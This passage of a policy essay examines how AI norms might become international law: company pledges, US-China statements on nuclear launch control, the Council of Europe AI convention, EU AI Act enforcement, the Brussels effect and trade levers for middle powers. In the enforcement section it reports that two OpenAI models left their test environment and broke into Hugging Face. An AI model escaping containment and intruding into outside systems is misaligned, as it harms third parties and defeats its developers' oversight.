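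### Do the companies' signatures matter?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. Their signatures matter in practice because they control some of the most capable models, but matter much less for customary international law, because companies' conduct does not count as state practice. Governments' reactions to that conduct do count, and the states that signed have at least endorsed what the companies promised. The United States, which has legal power over all three companies, did not sign.

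The American government has also obtained promises from technology companies. In late September 2026, technology executives signed an accord at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) put the accord's description as "morally binding" in quotation marks. In December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Google and Meta are among the six, so their absence from the Paris Call does not show that they reject outside scrutiny.

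As evidence of customary international law, the White House accord is closer to state practice than the Paris Call is, because a leading AI state arranged it and set the deadlines. But the phrase "morally binding" suggests that *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required, is missing. If the government had wanted to treat audits as a legal duty, even a domestic one, it could have asked Congress for a law.

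Company promises can still gain legal force within a country. In May 2024, at a separate AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The earlier promise made the law easier to defend, since the legislature was mostly asking developers to do what they said they already did. A company that breaks a public promise may also face claims that it deceived its customers. But California acted under its own powers, so the law does not show that anyone thinks international law requires these frameworks.

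The signatures may also help a state harmed by a model. If several developers have agreed to install shutdown mechanisms, another developer's host state can hardly claim that such mechanisms were unknown or impossible, which bears on whether that state took due care.

### Custom made by the leading states themselves

The two leading AI states could also create customary law without the declarations. Space law offers a precedent. In December 1963, when only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles on the use of outer space. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet delegate said that his government would also respect them. General Assembly declarations are not binding, but hardly anyone doubted that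 the two governments meant what they said. A treaty followed in 1967.

Human control over nuclear launch is the nearest equivalent in AI. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China refused to sign the Seoul text, which contained a similar pledge, in September 2024, but two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for such control in their own statement. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, including both leading AI states, have therefore taken this position in public. China's choice suggests that it may object less to a norm's content than to the forum in which other states wrote it.

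Human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons is not yet a customary rule. Practice is difficult to verify because launch procedures are secret, and the two presidents affirmed a "need", which is how governments describe a policy, whereas Stevenson had spoken of international law. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would also have to accept the rule, or at least stay silent when they could be expected to object. Most would probably have little reason to object, since no leader wants a machine to make the decision. If Washington and Beijing each said publicly that the law of war requires a human decision, a rule could form fairly quickly, and it would also bind states that had never attended a summit.

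The leading states can make permissive custom in the same way, and this is a bigger risk for the sponsors of AI norms. Horowitz and Kahn note that armies are already using new AI tools in Ukraine and Gaza. If powerful states openly use AI to choose targets, say that the law allows it, and hear no legal objection, their practice may come to support a legal permission to do so. The declarations might even help them. The A Coruña endorsers began by recognising that military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security" and can improve the protection of civilians. A government accused of relying too heavily on AI could quote that passage in its defence. States that think a particular use unlawful would have to object on legal grounds while it is still new.

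## European rules: a treaty open to the world and a law for one market

European governments have written binding rules on AI as well as declarations, and they have tried to extend those rules beyond Europe in two ways. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that governments outside Europe can join. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, even if the company's own government objects to the law.

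### A treaty that lets each party decide about companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI. It creates no new human rights. Its parties agree to apply the duties they already have to AI, and to take some specific steps. The main ones, from the full text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), are these:

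- People whose rights an AI system could significantly affect must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must have an authority to complain to.
- Governments must identify and reduce the risks of AI systems and, "where appropriate", require tests before first use.
- Each government must set up independent oversight and report to the other parties within two years of joining.

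The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It has no court of its own, so parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

The early drafts were stricter. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the published versions and finds that the first ones covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. They also gave people specific rights, including a right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of the specific rights.

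*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, uses interviews to explain the change. The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only on governments' use of AI, including use by contractors. Congress had not agreed on how to regulate companies, and President Biden's executive order on AI mostly covered federal agencies. American negotiators therefore wanted an "opt-in" model, which left companies out unless a government chose to include them. The European Commission wanted an "opt-out" model, which covered companies unless a government chose to exclude them. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the Americans, and the opt-in model largely prevailed.

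The Commission did get one thing in return, a requirement that every party address the risks companies create and declare how it will do so, either by applying the treaty's duties to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures". According to the treaty's explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary, so a government might try to meet this duty with company pledges like the ones in the White House accord.

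Stoyanova warns that the negotiating positions are secret, which makes any one state's influence hard to document. Hoxtell's account relies on leaks and on what participants chose to tell him. But the final text matches what the Americans reportedly asked for, so his account is probably right about companies.

The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had not given the Commission a mandate to agree, and the national security exemption stayed.

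Companies build the most capable models, but the treaty only requires each party to address companies' activities in some way and lets it choose how. This makes it harder to argue that the treaty could generate customary law. A court could reason as the North Sea judges did when they counted the right to opt out of the equidistance rule against that rule's being customary law.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

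In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts as one of the five but is not a member state, and none of its 27 members has signed separately. Four more signatories have to ratify, at least three of them Council of Europe members such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

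Ratification required little from the EU, which declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its existing AI Act. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's duties to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

The United States signed on the first day, and the Dutch register still lists its signature. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. As a signatory, the United States still has an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty would be hard to breach. The treaty exempts security and defence and lets each government choose its own measures for companies, so most American policies would be compatible with it.

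China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. Once the treaty is in force, states that did not negotiate it can join only by invitation and with the consent of every existing party, so a single party could keep China out. The treaty's concessions on companies have so far won signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain, but none of the four has ratified it. The 1994 seabed concessions, by contrast, brought nearly all the industrial states into the seabed regime.

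### The AI Act's rules for models

The EU can regulate what companies sell in its territory without anyone else's consent. The AI Act applies to a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou as soon as it offers a model on the EU market. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

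Every provider must document how it built and tested its model, and give companies that build products on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU need a representative in the EU. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act is stricter with models that pose "systemic risk", which means that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The leading developers had passed that level by 2023. A provider that reaches it must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of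 these models must:

- evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the models against theft and tampering.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they obey the law, while those that refuse must show this another way. The code thus spells out what an existing duty requires, much as the International Court of Justice said non-binding climate texts could. Here, though, the duty comes from EU law and a regulator can enforce it.

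OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Not signing the code does not exempt Meta or the Chinese companies from the law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

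For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web is right, more than thirty providers received them (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The questions covered safety and copyright.

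The Commission had particular reason to ask about safety because, in July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

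In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the Commission to go further, up to fines and removal from the market if necessary. Their strongest point is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare, including how much computing power they used. If a regulator cannot check a provider's declaration of 9 × 10^24 operations, it can do little to enforce a threshold of 10^25.

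### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow European rules everywhere because running one product line is cheaper than running two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She gives five conditions for it: the market must be too large to abandon; the regulator must have the skill to enforce its rules; the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere; they must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers; and companies must find it impractical to treat Europe separately. In a second form of the effect, other governments copy the rules into their own laws.

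Apple's responses to two EU laws show the effect and its limits. One law required phones to have a common charging port, and Apple changed the port on new iPhones worldwide. The other required Apple to allow rival app stores, and it did so in the EU but kept its restrictions in most other countries. Apple would have needed two phone designs to confine the new port to Europe, but it could limit the app store change with software that checks where a user lives.

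A company can easily limit labels on AI-generated images to Europe and send incident reports only to Brussels. Safety evaluations are harder to confine, because a developer usually trains one large model and sells it everywhere. If tests for the EU reveal that the model helps people make weapons, the developer will probably fix it for everyone. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread in this way, particularly through large American companies.

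The evidence so far is mixed. Several leading developers had promised tests and published safety frameworks before the code existed, so the code may have had little effect on their conduct outside Europe. Brookings says that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies, but it gives no example from AI.

Some governments have copied parts of the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes special duties on "high-impact" AI and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its compute threshold for safety duties is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure and the same as California's. Japan passed a law without penalties in 2025.

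Companies can also keep a product out of Europe for a while. In 2024 Meta's licence for its image-processing Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU, and Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation and Apple blamed competition law, so neither case is evidence about the AI Act in particular. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that builds an excluded model into a European product takes on the provider's duties.

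### Pressure from Washington and the 2026 amendments

The Trump administration regards EU digital rules as a trade barrier. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. That August, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against those companies, and to limit exports of American chips to them. The chip limits are the more serious threat for AI, because European data centres mostly run on American chips.

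In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and AI inside regulated products until August 2028. European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a delay, and the technical standards were not ready, so the postponement was not simply a concession to Washington. The same amendments also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and enforcement of the model rules began on schedule.

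The Commission may now have a little more room to pursue a global AI agreement. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for one since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss AI governance with Congress but expects it to take time.

### Where the AI Act stops

A company that breaks the Act can lose the EU market, but the EU cannot forbid it from selling the same model in Texas or Brazil. The Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses. It mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product the company sells or affects people's rights in the EU. This gap is important because developers increasingly have internal models that are stronger than the ones they sell.

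The American government can also cut off access to a model before Europe does, which weakens any European threat to exclude it. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

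Compliance with the Act contributes little to customary international law either. Companies comply because they want to sell in Europe, and the Act itself, like one country's ban on untested models, mainly supports the right of governments to set conditions for their own markets.

### What a coalition of middle powers could use

One market has limited influence over the leading AI states, so several authors want middle powers to work together. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four strategies, alongside specialising in one part of the supply chain, siding with one superpower, and spreading risk by using AI from several countries. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool computing power and research and commit to buying from one another.

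These states have four main assets, and each has a weakness as a source of pressure:

| Asset | Who holds it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others | Their own companies would lose access to the best models. |
| Chip-making equipment and memory | The Netherlands, whose company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits on chips), and South Korea, which leads in the fast memory that AI chips need | American export rules also reach some foreign equipment made with American technology. |
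| Talent | Britain, Canada, France and others | Many of the researchers already work for American companies. |
| Energy | Canada, Norway and the Gulf states, among others | The United States and China can also build power plants. |

Equipment is the strongest of the four positions. A coalition that withheld it could slow the supply of new chips, though chips already installed would keep working. But Brookings argues against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition is meant to avoid. The coalition it proposes would protect its members' freedom of choice without trying to make the United States or China accept a rule.

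Public purchasing would be a milder tool. If the members' hospitals, railways and power grids bought only models that had passed independent tests, developers would have a commercial reason to have their models tested. The members could do this without a treaty, and the conditions would apply only to their own purchases.

### The Montreal Protocol's precedent

Governments have used trade before to bring outsiders into a treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, above all CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters worried that production would move to countries that stayed out. Under article 4, the parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-parties and importing products containing CFCs from them. A non-party that showed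 it met the same limits could be exempt.

These rules imposed no duty on any non-party. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but would lose customers, and if it needed to import them it would lose suppliers. South Korea, which exported electronics and cars, joined in 1992. China and India joined at about the same time, after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. It is hard to separate the effect of the trade threat from that of the fund. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Each was bound by its own consent, so no one had to settle whether the limits had become customary law.

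In an AI version, members might agree to test frontier models and to stop buying AI services from countries that do not require equivalent tests. A country outside the agreement, such as the United States, could keep its own system and still sell to members if it showed that its testing was as good.

An AI coalition would differ greatly from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, though. The United States was one of the protocol's main sponsors, and the treaty could enter into force only once states representing two-thirds of world consumption had joined. The most important producers were inside the treaty and put pressure on smaller ones outside, whereas an AI coalition would begin without the two largest producers, the United States and China. Chemical companies were also keen to sell substitutes for CFCs, but a government that gives up the best American and Chinese models may have nothing comparable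 to offer its own industry. Import restrictions would also be harder to enforce, because customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border but anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model.

Money is another problem for Europe. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the EU hopes to raise €30 billion in public and private money for large AI computing centres. European governments still compete over where the centres will go and which national company will lead.

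Three of the coalition's likely members, the EU, Japan and South Korea, are also among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it did, Japan and South Korea, which depend on American troops and chips, would have to decide whether a testing agreement counted as duplicative.
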